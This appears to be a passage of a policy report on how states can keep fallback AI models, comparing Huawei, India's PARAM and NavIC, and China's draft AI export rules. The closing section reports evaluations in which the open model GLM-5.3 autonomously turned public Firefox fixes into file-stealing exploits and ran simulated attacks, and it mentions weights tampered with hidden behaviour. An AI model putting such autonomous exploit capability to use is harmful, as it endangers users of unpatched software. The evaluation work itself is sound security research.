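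Google's services correspond to the tools, updates and connections to other software that come with a closed AI service. Suppose a tax office's case-handling system relies on one provider's document search and email connections. If the provider withdrew, a local model might write equally good letters, but the system around it would stop working, much like a taxi app with no map. This is easier to fix than Huawei's problem because vLLM and similar programs accept requests in the format OpenAI's service uses, so a programmer can often connect an application to a local model in a few days. Search and other tools have to be replaced separately.

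Huawei's phone chips correspond to a ministry's AI accelerators, but a cut-off would hurt the ministry much more slowly than it hurt Huawei. Huawei needed a new chip for every phone it sold, so its sales collapsed as soon as its stocks ran low. A ministry can keep using the accelerators it owns, just as someone who bought a Huawei phone in 2018 could keep using the phone. Russia's cloud companies are closer to Huawei's position because they have to serve more customers every year and so need more accelerators.

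### Where the comparison breaks

The Huawei case makes a fallback look harder than it is in one respect, because a phone needs support from thousands of outside companies and a model needs very few. For example, the full version of the mobile operator Three's customer app worked on new Huawei phones only if the customer copied it from an old phone. Huawei's app store, AppGallery, offered just a "quick app" that led to a login page. Three had little reason to do more for a small number of customers. By contrast, the canton of Ticino can translate documents with Apertus even if nobody else uses the model.

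Huawei's experience makes a fallback look easier than it would be for AI, because phone software ages more slowly than AI models. A phone system from 2019 still makes calls and opens most websites, and app developers usually support old versions for years. Huawei could spend five years replacing Android's code because the old code remained good enough for its Chinese customers. K3 would fall behind the closed models much faster, and a team defending a power grid couldn't wait five years for a better model.

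Source code is also more useful to have than weights. Huawei's engineers could read Android's code, check it for anything suspicious and replace it piece by piece until none remained. Nobody can read K3's weights that way, or turn K3 into a next-generation model by replacing one part at a time.

### Did the embargo create a stronger competitor?

Many people think the American restrictions backfired. ChinaTechNews.com's *Sanctions Be Damned* (2026) calls Huawei's latest folding phone, which costs about $2,800 and has a Huawei-designed processor, a "nightmare realized" for Apple and Washington. In 2025 Huawei led the Chinese phone market for the first time in five years. Its share reached 23% in the second quarter of 2026, according to DoNews' *2026 年第二季度中国智能手机出货量同比下降 2%*. TechNode's *Huawei grows as China’s smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (2026) reports that Huawei grew in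 the third quarter even as the Chinese market shrank by 15.4%.

Huawei's phone business, though, is much weaker than it was. The company sells about a fifth as many phones as in 2019, and its consumer business brought in around $51 billion in 2025, down from roughly $68 billion in 2020. The sale of Honor explains some of both declines. Before the embargo, Huawei was growing quickly and designing its own chips, so it might have become a stronger rival to Apple if the embargo hadn't happened.

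The argument works better for Huawei's independence than for its sales. The company says it has "basically gotten rid of the dependence on US technologies". That is probably an exaggeration, because the Commerce Department warned in 2025 that American technology had probably gone into Huawei's AI chips. Even so, Washington would harm Huawei much less by withdrawing Google's apps or TSMC's chips today, because the company has already learned to manage without them. Huawei now buys Chinese chips with money it used to spend on foreign ones.

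Few dependent states could repeat this. Chinese customers bought 282 million phones in 2025, and Huawei could sell to them without Google. In *Huawei’s HarmonyOS NEXT Platform Needs to Develop Its Value Proposition*, ABI Research expected Huawei to rely mainly on that market and on a growing preference for Chinese brands. Government subsidies for phone buyers also largely drove Huawei's return to first place in China in early 2025, according to TechInsights' *Huawei Ranks Top in China Smartphone Market in Q1 2025*.

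Huawei also had far more money than any national model programme. Yicai Global's *Huawei’s First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* (2026) reports that the company spent 121.4 billion yuan, about $18 billion, on research and development in the first half of 2026. That is about 240 times the high estimate of Apertus's cost, $75 million. Even with these advantages, Huawei needed about three years after the chip cut-off to get advanced phone chips made in China, and more than five years after losing Google to release a phone operating system without Android code.

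## India after it was refused a supercomputer and satellite positioning

Huawei has been replacing American technology since 2019, with billions of dollars a year to spend on it. India started much earlier and with far less money. It set out to build its own supercomputers in the late 1980s and approved its own satellite navigation system in 2006. Both worked, but in March 2026 the navigation system stopped giving positions for almost nine months because another of its clocks had failed.

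### The Cray India could buy and the one it couldn't

Cray, an American company, made the best-known supercomputers of the 1980s. *C-DAC's PARAM* (IIT Kanpur, 2019) repeats the usual account, in which the United States denied India a Cray that it needed for weather forecasting. India responded in 1988 by setting up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build a supercomputer of its own.

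The Indian government reported only a partial refusal at the time. In November 1987 K. Natwar Singh, a minister of state for external affairs, told the upper house of parliament that Washington had agreed to release one model, the XMP-14. The larger XMP-24 was "not considered releasable", according to Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987). Singh said the smaller machine met India's needs and had the same processors as the larger one.

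India's weather service got a Cray supercomputer, but with limits on who could use it. Halan (1993), in *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers*, relayed a summary of a Washington Post report that mentions aeronautical engineers who wanted the machine for urgent work on a combat aircraft and missiles. They couldn't get access, and the Indian press complained of "American highhandedness".

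The same report describes a sale that did collapse, of a $10 million X-MP that Cray built around 1990 for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials feared that India would use it for nuclear weapons research and proposed stationing Cray's representatives at the institute. India objected and, after a two-year dispute, pulled out in December 1992. India had founded C-DAC more than four years earlier, so the failed sale can't have been the reason. In 1988 India had neither a bigger Cray nor the freedom to use any Cray as it liked.

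### PARAM and its imported processors

A Cray of that period relied on a few very fast processors. C-DAC had no comparable processors, so it split each problem into pieces and had many cheap ones work on them at once. It chose the transputer, a chip designed to be linked to others like it. Geospatial World notes that the transputer was English and so outside the American embargo.

C-DAC delivered a PARAM 8000 with 64 transputers in 1991, three years after it was founded. By 1993 it was selling a second version, the PARAM 8600, which already used an American chip: it had 256 transputers and 64 faster Intel i860s. The PARAM 8600's reported peak speed was 6 gigaflops (billion calculations a second), on paper about thirty times that of a single-processor Cray X-MP. A PARAM cost around $350,000, while most Crays cost millions. The 14 buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany.

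Peak speed assumes that every processor is always busy, but in practice processors spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*, from the mid-1990s, calls a 2-gigaflop PARAM theoretically ten times as powerful as Cray's J-90. That is true only if the PARAM is compared with a single J-90 processor, and Cray sold the machine with up to 32.

PARAM's buyers also had to adapt their programs. Lokesh Bhasin, who had left C-DAC for Cray's new owner, compared the Cray and PARAM to "a product and a prototype". Bhasin worked for a competitor, but the weather centre's plans support his remark. After arranging for some of its Cray programs to run on three Indian supercomputers, it reportedly planned to buy a newer Cray. PARAM did better with India's space agency, ISRO, which needed to process radar images. ISRO's earlier clusters had lost too much time passing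 data between computers, and PARAM solved this problem satisfactorily.

### What happened to the controls

About seven years after the refusal, Cray was selling in India again, with models much more advanced than the X-MP, according to India Environment Portal's copy of the same article. Outlook India reports that Cray was cutting its prices to win back Indian customers. C-DAC had sold 30 machines by then, four of them abroad.

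PARAM probably helped break the embargo, because the 1987 agreement provided for regular talks so that American exports would reflect "India's increasing capability". Washington also had less and less reason to protect the X-MP's technology, which was already eleven years old in 1993. Vijay Bhatkar, who ran C-DAC, suspected a different motive and said the Americans now wanted to stop an Indian supercomputer industry from developing.

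People in Washington disagreed about whether the policy had worked. A Cray official said the government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against nuclear proliferation, thought India's need to build PARAM vindicated the policy, and compared PARAM to a pistol and the Cray to an assault rifle. Milhollin has a point about the delay, but the United States had no say in how India used PARAM, whereas it could set conditions on a Cray.

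C-DAC still makes PARAM computers, but nearly four decades of work have not made India independent. Woodward and Rogoyski write that India's AI programme still depends on foreign capital and chips.

### Did the United States deny India GPS in 1999?

In the Kargil War of mid-1999, India fought to drive Pakistani troops off mountain ridges on its side of Kashmir. According to a popular story, the Indian military asked for GPS data for the region, the United States refused, and India therefore built its own system. Brown Pundits (2014) reposted a typical version. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* cites the story from a Times of India article published in April 2014, fifteen years after the war.

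The evidence that India was refused satellite positioning during the Kargil war is thin. Ajey Lele (2016), an Indian defence analyst, found no official public information about such a refusal, only a few media references. Indian pilots certainly had GPS during the war. They used GPS receivers and stopwatches to bomb at night, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air War at the Top of the World* (2012) credits GPS-aided bombing from safer heights with much of their improvement. A retired air vice marshal gave Chauhan much the same account in *GPS fixed in fighter aircraft for 1st time in Kargil war* (2024).

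The story also makes little technical sense. GPS satellites broadcast continuously, and anyone with a receiver can work out their position without requesting data. The Chennai Centre for China Studies suggests that GPS data would have revealed Pakistani troop movements, but GPS gives only the receiver's own location, so this version of the story may confuse GPS with satellite photographs. India may have asked for the more accurate military signal and been refused. But nobody has documented that, and the government did not approve an Indian system until May 2006.

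India had reason to fear losing GPS even apart from Kargil. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. The director of one of India's space centres said that some countries "can deny you the service in times of conflict".

### NavIC's clocks and late replacements

India's satellite positioning system, NavIC, covers the country and about 1,500 kilometres around it. The government approved 14.2 billion rupees for it and expected it to be ready by December 2011, according to The Wire (2018). ISRO launched the seven satellites between July 2013 and April 2016, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Chapter 7 Department Of Space of Report No.2 of 2018* (2018). By March 2017, ISRO had spent $375–380 million on the system, including launches and ground stations, according to The Space Review's *NavIC*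 (2026).

Each satellite broadcasts the time, and a receiver works out its distance from the signal's delay. Because the receiver's own clock is slightly wrong, the distance it measures to satellite *i* is

*d<sub>i</sub>* = *r<sub>i</sub>* + *c* × *b*,

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the true distance, *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the receiver's clock error. The receiver's three coordinates and *b* make four unknowns, so it needs four satellites. The satellites' clocks have to be far better, because an error of a millionth of a second puts the distance out by 300 metres.

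ISRO bought the clocks for the first satellites from the Swiss company SpectraTime, and they began to fail. Wikipedia's *Indian Regional Navigation Satellite System* lists nine failures among the 24 clocks in orbit by May 2018. A replacement satellite was lost in a failed launch in August 2017. In January 2025 another, NVS-02, reached space but was stuck in the wrong orbit because a valve in its engine did not open.

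| Date | Satellites giving positions | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | System in service since April 2018 |
| July 2025 | 4 | Clock failures; NVS-02 in the wrong orbit |
| March 2026 | 3 | Last clock on IRNSS-1F stopped |
| December 2026 | 4 | NVS-03 entered service |

Only the timing of the March failure was bad luck. IRNSS-1F had just completed its planned ten years, so ISRO had known for a decade roughly when it would need a successor. In July 2025 the government still expected to launch NVS-03 by the end of that year, according to The Week's *Only four of 11 NavIC satellites provide PNT services Jitendra Singh* (2025). It launched on 30 October 2026. If it had launched on time, NavIC would probably have kept working.

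Prokerala's *Dr Jitendra Singh lauds ISRO operationalising NVS-03; NavIC regains position* (2026) reports that NVS-03 began service on 3 December. The satellite carries an Indian-made atomic clock as well as bought ones, which reduces one risk. But NavIC again has only four working satellites and no spare, and one of them, IRNSS-1B, has been in orbit since 2014. NavIC needs three more launches to reach its full set of seven, and in August the minister responsible gave no dates for them, according to ThePrint.

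Few people noticed the outage. The Week (2026) explains that nearly all modern receivers also use GPS and the European, Russian and Chinese systems, so navigation apps kept working. NavIC's time signals also remained usable, because a bank or power station that already knows its location only has to solve for the clock error. India lost only its independence from foreign positioning systems, which would have mattered in a crisis.

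### Europe's Galileo had the same clocks

Europe's Galileo satellite positioning system is a closer parallel to the position of America's allies today. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Europe built it despite decades of alliance with Washington, because assurances about a system that one state controls are never fully credible. By January 2017 it was a €10 billion project (about $11 billion), according to *'Failed' clocks fresh blow for Europe's Galileo satnav* (2017). That is nearly thirty times what India had spent, though Galileo covers the whole world.

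Galileo was slow to build even with Europe's money. It offered its first services in December 2016, more than sixteen years after the United States stopped degrading GPS. By then Europe had launched 18 satellites and needed to launch 14 more, including two spares, to complete the system.

It did not protect Europe from the clock problem either. Galileo also used SpectraTime clocks, and in January 2017 the European Space Agency's (ESA) *Galileo clock anomalies under investigation* reported trouble on five of the 18 satellites. ESA asked India whether the failures had a common cause, according to Spaceflight101's *ESA studies multiple Atomic Clock Failures on Galileo Navigation Satellites*. Europe and India had both tried to stop depending on an American system, but they ended up depending on the same Swiss supplier for their clocks.

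Galileo kept working because Europe had paid for more spares. Each Galileo satellite carries four clocks and needs only one. Engineers could also refurbish the clocks on eight satellites that had not yet launched, whereas India had already launched all seven of its original satellites.

### Weights do not wear out

PARAM is an encouraging precedent for a country planning a fallback. C-DAC had a useful machine in three years because it used a processor that Washington didn't control rather than waiting until it could make its own. Like SEA-LION, though, PARAM needed a foreign supplier for its main component.

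The clocks show the risk of sharing components. Yandex, T-Bank and AI Singapore have all built models on Qwen, so a hidden flaw in Qwen could affect all of them at once. A government that keeps two fallback models should choose ones built on different base models.

An open-weight model is easier to back up than a satellite. India has to build and launch every spare satellite, and no technician can reach one in orbit to change its clock. A country can store Kimi K3 in ten places for the price of ten disks, and the file will be identical in 2040. The machines that run it do wear out, and they need a minimum number of working accelerators, just as NavIC needs a minimum number of working satellites. K3's weights fill more than five of the eight accelerators in AMD's server, so the server can't hold the model once three have failed. But a technician can replace those three in an afternoon if there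 are spares in the building.

Satellites are a better fallback in other ways. NavIC's civilian signal is accurate to about 5–20 metres, which will be as useful for guiding a ship in 2030 as it was in 2018. K3 will become outdated much faster. India can also build the next satellite itself, whereas few countries could train a successor to K3.

Neglect is a danger for both NavIC and a fallback AI model. The Space Review attributes NavIC's decline partly to late replacement satellites and to the priority India gave to more glamorous missions. It adds that few Indian phone users have easy access to NavIC, so there was little public pressure to keep it running. A ministry that uses Claude every day could similarly fail to maintain a local server that nobody uses. The best protection is to use the fallback for regular work. Officials in the canton of Ticino translate with Apertus, so they would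 quickly notice if it stopped working.

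## China's draft export rules and the supply of future open models

A government can keep a local model working by using it every day, but it can't make a foreign lab publish the next one. In early December 2026, the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. A country that wants to keep its fallback close to the frontier therefore depends mostly on a few Chinese companies and on the Chinese government, which spent the second half of 2026 working out what those companies may send abroad.

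### Why Chinese laboratories give their weights away

Giving away an expensive model makes sense for a company that would struggle to sell access to it. Many foreign firms won't send confidential documents to a server in China but will run a Chinese model on their own machines. American chip controls also leave Chinese developers short of accelerators, so they probably couldn't meet worldwide demand for paid access. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* credits downloadable weights with helping Chinese models spread abroad. Alibaba has another reason to give Qwen away, because many customers run it on cloud machines they rent from Alibaba.

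The Chinese state has encouraged the release of open models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese policy documents link openness to attracting developers, setting technical standards and relying less on foreign technology. The five-year plan for 2021–2025 made open source part of national digital strategy. In 2024 Alibaba published over a hundred versions of Qwen 2.5 for download, and Z.ai and Moonshot, which had kept some models closed, became more open.

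In July 2026 an official said that Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). That is more than one download for every person alive, but most are probably repeats, since a cloud server may download the same file each time it restarts.

### Did American export controls make open models more popular?

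Jin and colleagues looked for evidence that American pressure had pushed Chinese developers towards open AI. They counted forks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes to use or change it. They compared the counts in the weeks around four events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip-making, and the chip export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

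For each project, they measured the change in weekly forks from the week before the event. If Δ is that change, their main estimate is

(Δ<sub>China, AI</sub> − Δ<sub>US, AI</sub>) − (Δ<sub>China, other</sub> − Δ<sub>US, other</sub>),

where "AI" means projects related to language models and "other" means the rest. The second bracket removes anything that made Chinese programmers busier in general, such as the end of a holiday.

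Forks of AI projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group and 0.012 in the American group. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork a week for every eight projects. The gap was largest around the export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips.

The study had no data on where the programmers were, so it counted a fork as Chinese if it happened at or before hour 17 of the day and as American if it happened later. If the times were in Universal Time, as GitHub's records normally are, the "Chinese" hours run from 8 a.m. to almost 2 a.m. in Beijing but also cover the European working day and the morning in New York. The "Chinese" period is also three times as long as the "American" one, so even a uniform worldwide increase would look about three times as large in the Chinese group. The measured increase was twelve times as large, which is harder to attribute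 to the way the day was divided.

Other events could have contributed. DeepSeek published its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the controls and so within the five weeks that the study tracked after each event. A popular new Chinese model would have increased forks even without the controls.

Jin and colleagues describe their result as an association, which seems right. They also studied people's use of open tools, whereas the supply of new open models depends on companies choosing to publish them. The study makes it plausible that chip controls increased the Chinese audience for open models, but it can't show that Moonshot would stop publishing its weights if the controls were lifted.

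### From the July talks to the October draft

Chinese officials began private talks in June 2026 about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) took part. The options ranged from registering basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

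Reuters reported the talks on 7 July. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) relays that the restrictions might cover open-weight models as well as closed ones, and that officials had discussed making the theft or leak of model technology a national security offence. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the ministry had asked the three companies whether and how they could stop foreigners from downloading weights, according to Il Foglio's *Now it is China that wants to restrict the West's access* (2026).

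That July, President Xi Jinping opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference with a call to "encourage open-source development and openness, cooperation and sharing". Beijing had reasons for both the speech and the talks, since open models win foreign users but the most capable ones may help foreign attackers. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from a Washington think tank that is hawkish on China, attributes the talks to growing concern about what Chinese models could do in a cyberattack, and compares them to the American order of June.

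Two lawyers who took part in the discussions said the published draft reflected many of the companies' suggestions, according to *谭谈："中国AI禁令"是怎么回事*. Yuyuan Tantian, which published the article, is a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, so it had reason to present the process as friendly.

### What the draft catalogue covers

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In their joint Notice No. 48 of 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Fourteen of the 40 would go on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list.

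The draft would prohibit exports of large models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for data that bears on national security or the foundations of the economy. It would also prohibit exports of high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, and of AI technology for generating malicious code. Exporters would need a licence for technology that uses AI to search for software flaws, and for models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category.

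A separate threshold decides which leading models are restricted. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*, reports that a model's core technology would need a licence if it met any one of these tests:

- Its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It is among the ten most capable models in the world.

The first threshold, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, is the same as in the Biden administration's abandoned diffusion rule, but it may cover few Chinese models. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so by the six-operations rule it would reach 10<sup>26</sup> only after about 160 trillion tokens of training, more than ten times as many as Apertus was trained on. K3 is well above the size threshold, as are Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below it but ranks in the top ten.

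A company could avoid the size test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The ranking test is harder to avoid or predict, because a model's rank depends on what everyone else releases. The ministry has promised to remove outdated technology from the list, according to its answers in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

Meeting the threshold doesn't settle whether a model can leave China, because the treatment depends on how it leaves.

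| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Has already published the weights | Not covered |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Not covered |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs an unpublished model on a foreign customer's machines | Ordinary licence |

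The ministry explained these distinctions in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). It said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and API access doesn't move the weights. Washington's June order on Claude treated the same kind of use as needing an export licence.

The draft rules' exclusion of published technology is mostly practical, since China can't use licensing to take back a copy of K3 already downloaded in Chile. It also reassures foreign developers who have already built on Chinese models that their work won't become illegal under Chinese law.

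The draft rules would leave foreign use of Chinese AI through APIs alone but make it harder for a country to prepare for losing that access. Beijing or the company could cut off an API within hours. A country with the weights could run the model without depending on either, but the draft requires a licence to transfer them. If Indonesia's health ministry wanted to run ERNIE 5.0 on its own servers, Baidu would need an ordinary licence because it has not published the model's weights. The ministry could download K3, whose weights are already public, without anyone's permission.

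An automatic licence for new open releases is a light requirement, since the ministry says a company can export a model as soon as it reports it. But the licence gives officials a record of each release and a step at which they could later intervene. Changing "automatic" to "case by case" would take much less work than building a new licensing system. The automatic licence also doesn't seem to cover anything on the prohibited list, so a model trained on core data presumably could not be exported, even as an open release.

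Governments that join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted, may get easier terms. The ministry promised "more facilitation and support" for technology that members need for training and joint projects. This could help a small state rely less on Washington, but it would then depend on Beijing's goodwill.

### What changed after 16 October

The ministries began collecting information before the catalogue was final. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or come under foreign control. They must name the recipient, the destination and the intended use. Rong traces the concern about foreign control to Manus, a Chinese-built AI agent whose developers moved to Singapore and agreed to sell to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026.

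According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and foreign licensing within six days. This showed that the new procedure could be quick. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, points out that the registration did not open a new market, because foreigners were already using DeepSeek. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, while the consultation was still open.

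The consultation closed on 15 November. The notice set no deadline for the final catalogue, and companies have to keep registering until it takes effect. The ministries' previous revision, which added battery technology, took from January to July 2025. At that pace, the AI rules would arrive in spring 2027.

In the summer, Gradient Flow advised developers to watch how Chinese laboratories released their next models, because a change in release practice would probably appear before any formal ban. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot kept publishing model weights in the autumn, but Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without releasing its weights.

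### The American argument over Chinese weights

The US government could also reduce the supply of Chinese models. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China, which could have made downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime. That June, members of both parties proposed the narrower No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep federal agencies from using AI from China and other rival states.

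OpenAI and Anthropic have argued for restrictions. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was state-controlled, and suggested bans on Chinese models that put privacy or security at risk. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of training on Claude's answers, and warns that models made this way may lack Claude's safeguards. In that case, it argues, publishing their weights would spread dangerous abilities beyond any government's control. The security argument may be right even though both companies compete with free Chinese models.

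Supporters of open weights replied with two letters in July 2026, one from start-ups and one from Microsoft, Nvidia and others. According to Jin and colleagues, the second letter argued that American leadership depends partly on widely used open models. The signatories had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells accelerators to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft's cloud hosts models from many developers, and start-ups often build on Chinese weights because they are cheap.

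A ban could only partly work, because it couldn't remove the copies people already have. Hosting sites are the easiest targets. Hugging Face, where most people get open weights, is based in New York and would have to obey an American order to take Chinese models down. American cloud companies would have to stop offering them. Users elsewhere could still go to ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting site, unless the Chinese government told Alibaba to block foreigners.

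Policing what companies do in private would be much harder. Jin and colleagues searched American patents for the names of AI models and found Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost no mention of Qwen or DeepSeek, even though researchers at American companies regularly discussed the Chinese models in their papers. Jin and colleagues suggest that lawyers avoid naming these models in patents. Timing may also explain part of the gap, because patent applications usually stay secret for eighteen months and the Chinese models became popular later. But if companies already use Chinese models without saying so, a ban would give them a stronger reason to keep quiet.

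The rule would also have to define which models count as Chinese. Cosine, the British company building Lumen Sovereign, based an earlier model on Kimi K2.6, and AI Singapore has built versions of SEA-LION on Qwen. A ban that covered such derivatives could stop a London bank from using a British product in its New York office, but companies could easily evade a ban that exempted derivatives by fine-tuning a Chinese model for a few days.

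A dependent state is more likely to face indirect American pressure than a ban on Chinese models. American law doesn't ordinarily govern what software a Chilean ministry runs, but Washington can attach conditions to chip exports, as it did when it limited the UAE's cooperation with China. If those conditions ruled out Chinese models, a government would have to choose between the best accelerators and the best open-weight models.

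### When a company simply stops

Even without an export rule, a company can quickly stop releasing its leading models openly, as Meta did. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended open release partly by arguing that selling access to models was not Meta's business. A year later he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and Meta kept its leading model of 2026 closed. The national models built on Meta's Llama still work, but their developers need another supplier for the next base model.

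Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed is consistent with its usual practice. It also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed while publishing smaller models, so the open version of Qwen3.8-Max was the exception. Yandex, T-Bank and AI Singapore have all built on those smaller models and can manage without a Max model, but a country that wants a local substitute for the best closed models needs one. The decision came around the end of the consultation, but that doesn't prove the draft rules influenced Alibaba, which would have enough reason to keep its best model closed if it thought it could charge for it.

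Companies outside China that still publish open models have different motives, which roughly indicate how long they will continue. Nvidia's motive looks the most durable, because every organisation that runs Nemotron needs accelerators, which Nvidia sells. Google and OpenAI publish Gemma and GPT-OSS but sell stronger closed models, so they have little reason to let the free ones catch up. Amazon, which published Ergo, earns money from hosting. The American start-up Reflection released Beam in October and has made open weights its main selling point, though Meta used to promote open weights in a similar way.

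The French company Mistral published Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, with 675 billion parameters and a licence that allows commercial use. Mistral also sells help with installing models on customers' own machines, so a government that fears losing foreign services is a natural customer. Switzerland publishes Apertus for the public's benefit and doesn't need to earn money from it, but Apertus is the weakest of these models for difficult work.

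The US government also wants more American open models. The Department of Energy has started a Genesis Open Models Initiative for scientific research, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign of growing official interest. If Chinese releases stopped tomorrow, a dependent state would still have new models to download. Based on December's figures, it would start about three months further behind, and the gap might grow because American companies would face less competition from free models.

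### What a national archive would keep

New rules in China or the United States can't delete model files that another country's government has already stored. They can stop the next release, remove the public download page or make a model legally awkward to use. Licences can also exclude whole regions. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, withholds rights to its multimodal models from companies based in the European Union. A developer that changes its terms for a new version usually can't change them for existing copies, but a government should be able to prove which terms came with its copy.

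That is a good reason to store models on the day they are released. At one gigabit per second, K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours to download. A country with only the ninety minutes that Anthropic had to obey the June order would get 43% of the file, which is unusable by itself. Unusually heavy traffic could also slow the download.

Storing the models would be cheap. Twenty models the size of K3 would fill about 31 terabytes. At $50 a terabyte, a cautious estimate of hard disk prices, one set would cost around $1,600, and keeping copies in five cities would cost less than $8,000 in total. Employing a few people to choose, check and test the models would cost far more.

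To run K3, the archive would need the model's tokenizer and configuration files as well as its weights, plus a compatible version of a program such as vLLM and the drivers that program requires. Archivists should store all of these together and start the model from the stored files, without an internet connection, to find out what is missing. They should also store smaller models, which would still run if most of the accelerators had failed. National teams would also need the base models and training data they use to be in the archive.

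Each file also needs a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even a single bit. An archive is useful even when thousands of other people have copies of a popular model, because after a takedown a government might have to get its copy from a stranger, and someone could have added hidden behaviour to the weights. If the government had recorded the hash from the developer's own page on release day, it could check a stranger's copy in minutes. A government that had archived the model could also lend its copy to a neighbour that had stored nothing, if the licence allowed it.

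An archive can't supply new models, so if open releases stopped, its best model would fall steadily further behind the closed ones. But a government that archives every strong release as it comes out would have the last one published before the supply stopped. If Beijing had ended open releases on 5 November 2026, a country with an up-to-date archive would have had K3.1 Pro, while one that had stored a model in June and added none since would have had GLM-5.2.

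## What open release costs in safety: GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

A criminal gang can archive an open-weight model as easily as a government can. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published its weights about two weeks later. Since then, anyone with a few servers has been able to run a model that can break into software on its own. This affects people everywhere, including in countries that never download it. A government that adopts an open-weight model also takes on other risks, such as slanted answers and faults that its tests may not find.

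### From Firefox fixes to working attacks

Mozilla develops the Firefox browser in public, so anyone can read a security fix before the update that contains it reaches users. The time in between is called the patch gap. Attackers could always study such fixes for clues, but doing so used to take a lot of time and skill.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether GLM-5.3 could do this. For each version of Firefox, Epoch AI gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public on the day of release. The model had to make a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) adds that the model had a few simple tools and worked without help after one opening instruction.

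GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and a successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing per version.

A newcomer would pay more than that, since Epoch spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early trials and a realistic offline test environment. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second, previously unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so repeating the attacks should be harder. Epoch spent roughly another $100,000 on similar attempts against Google's Chrome, which failed. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed.

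Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. According to KIberblick, Epoch's team worries more about routers and phones, which often go weeks or months without a fix. A hospital with old routers faces this risk whether or not its government has ever used GLM-5.3.

Other testers also found a big improvement. The AI security company Irregular ran 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

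### Why nobody can recall or lock the weights

When Anthropic learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, it could add a new classifier for every user at once. Z.ai can do the same only for customers of its own service. It has no connection to the copies of GLM-5.3 on other people's machines, so it can't update them, switch them off or find out how they are used.

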